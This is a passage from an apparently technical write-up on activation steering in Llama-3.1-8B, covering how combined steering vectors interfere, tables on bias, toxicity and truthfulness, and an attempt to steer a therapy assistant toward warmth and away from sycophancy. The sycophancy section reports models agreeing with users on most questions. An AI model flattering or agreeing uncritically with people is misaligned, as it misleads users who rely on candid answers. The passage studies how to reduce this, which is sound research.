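The new coordinates halved the interference, but this could be partly because they shift the hidden state less. Before rescaling, moving a setting from −1 to 1 shifts the hidden state by one difference of means with the new coordinates and by two with ordinary addition. The lowest figure, 0.355, came from fixing the behaviour's own dot product last, which suggests that these behaviours depend on their dot products. Joint solving would fix both dot products at once and might give both behaviours this advantage, but the comparison does not include joint solving.

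A test with three goals at once also suggests that setting levels matters more than the new coordinates. The figures are the percentages of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the unbiased, non-toxic or truthful answer:

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary addition | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Set levels | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
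| Set levels in the new coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

### Is warmth really linked to sycophancy?

A therapy assistant should be warm without agreeing with everything a patient says. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to achieve this by steering against sycophancy and toward warmth. Higher percentages mean more of the trait:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
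| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, set levels in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Setting levels recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still less warm than it was without steering. The researchers partly blame their examples. Each was meant to show only one trait, but many showed both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic.

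Unbalanced examples can create an overlap between concept vectors that does not exist in the model. Suppose warmth and sycophancy have separate coordinates, each 1 when the trait is present and 0 when it is absent, but 80 per cent of the warm examples are sycophantic, compared with 30 per cent of the cold ones. Subtracting the cold average from the warm average gives a warmth vector of (1, 0.5). If the sycophancy examples are unbalanced in the same way, their vector is (0.5, 1), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8.

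Orthogonalizing the sycophancy vector would not repair this. It gives (−0.3, 0.6), which reduces warmth as it increases sycophancy, while the warmth vector still contains sycophancy. Rotating the two vectors apart by equal angles would recover (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only because the two sets of examples are equally flawed. It would be better to write equal numbers of warm and cold sycophantic replies, and equal numbers of warm and cold candid replies, then recompute both vectors.

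With enough replies that are both warm and candid, one can also compute a vector for the combination directly. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of personality tendencies in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using more than 2,000 descriptions of fictional characters. They added each character's scores on the two tendencies, then subtracted the average hidden state of the ten characters with the lowest totals from that of the ten with the highest.

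The best weighted sum of the two separate vectors came close to this joint vector. With the joint vector scaled to length 1, the part that the sum could not reproduce had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.77 for vectors from unrelated pairs. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92 between the sum and the joint vector, and some of the remaining difference may be noise from using so few characters. The researchers did not test whether the joint vector steers better than the weighted sum.

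If the side effect persists with balanced examples, the link may be real. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which Ogasawara and colleagues cite, found such a link in models that were trained rather than steered. Before concluding that steering shows the same link, one should check that the measure of warmth does not simply reward agreement, for instance by having people rate warm replies that correct the user.

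For a real link, the operator can solve for the strengths using measured effects instead of cosines. In the personality table for Llama, a full swing of the openness vector changes openness by 2.90 and neuroticism by −3.00, while a full swing of the neuroticism vector changes them by −1.38 and 3.25. To raise openness by 1 point and leave neuroticism unchanged, we solve

2.90p − 1.38q = 1

−3.00p + 3.25q = 0

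and get p = 0.62 and q = 0.57. We therefore have to add some of the neuroticism vector, although the two vectors are orthogonal. Extraversion would still rise by about 0.9, so protecting it as well requires a third equation and a third vector. This calculation also works when two vectors affect each other unequally, but it assumes that their effects add up, so the combination needs its own test.

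By the same calculation, reducing sycophancy by 39 points without losing warmth would take about 0.9 times the original push against sycophancy and 7 times the original push toward warmth. A push that large is far beyond the range in which steering works, so with these vectors the operator has to accept less warmth or a smaller reduction in sycophancy. The operator could also try a prompt that asks for kind but candid answers and test it on the same questions.
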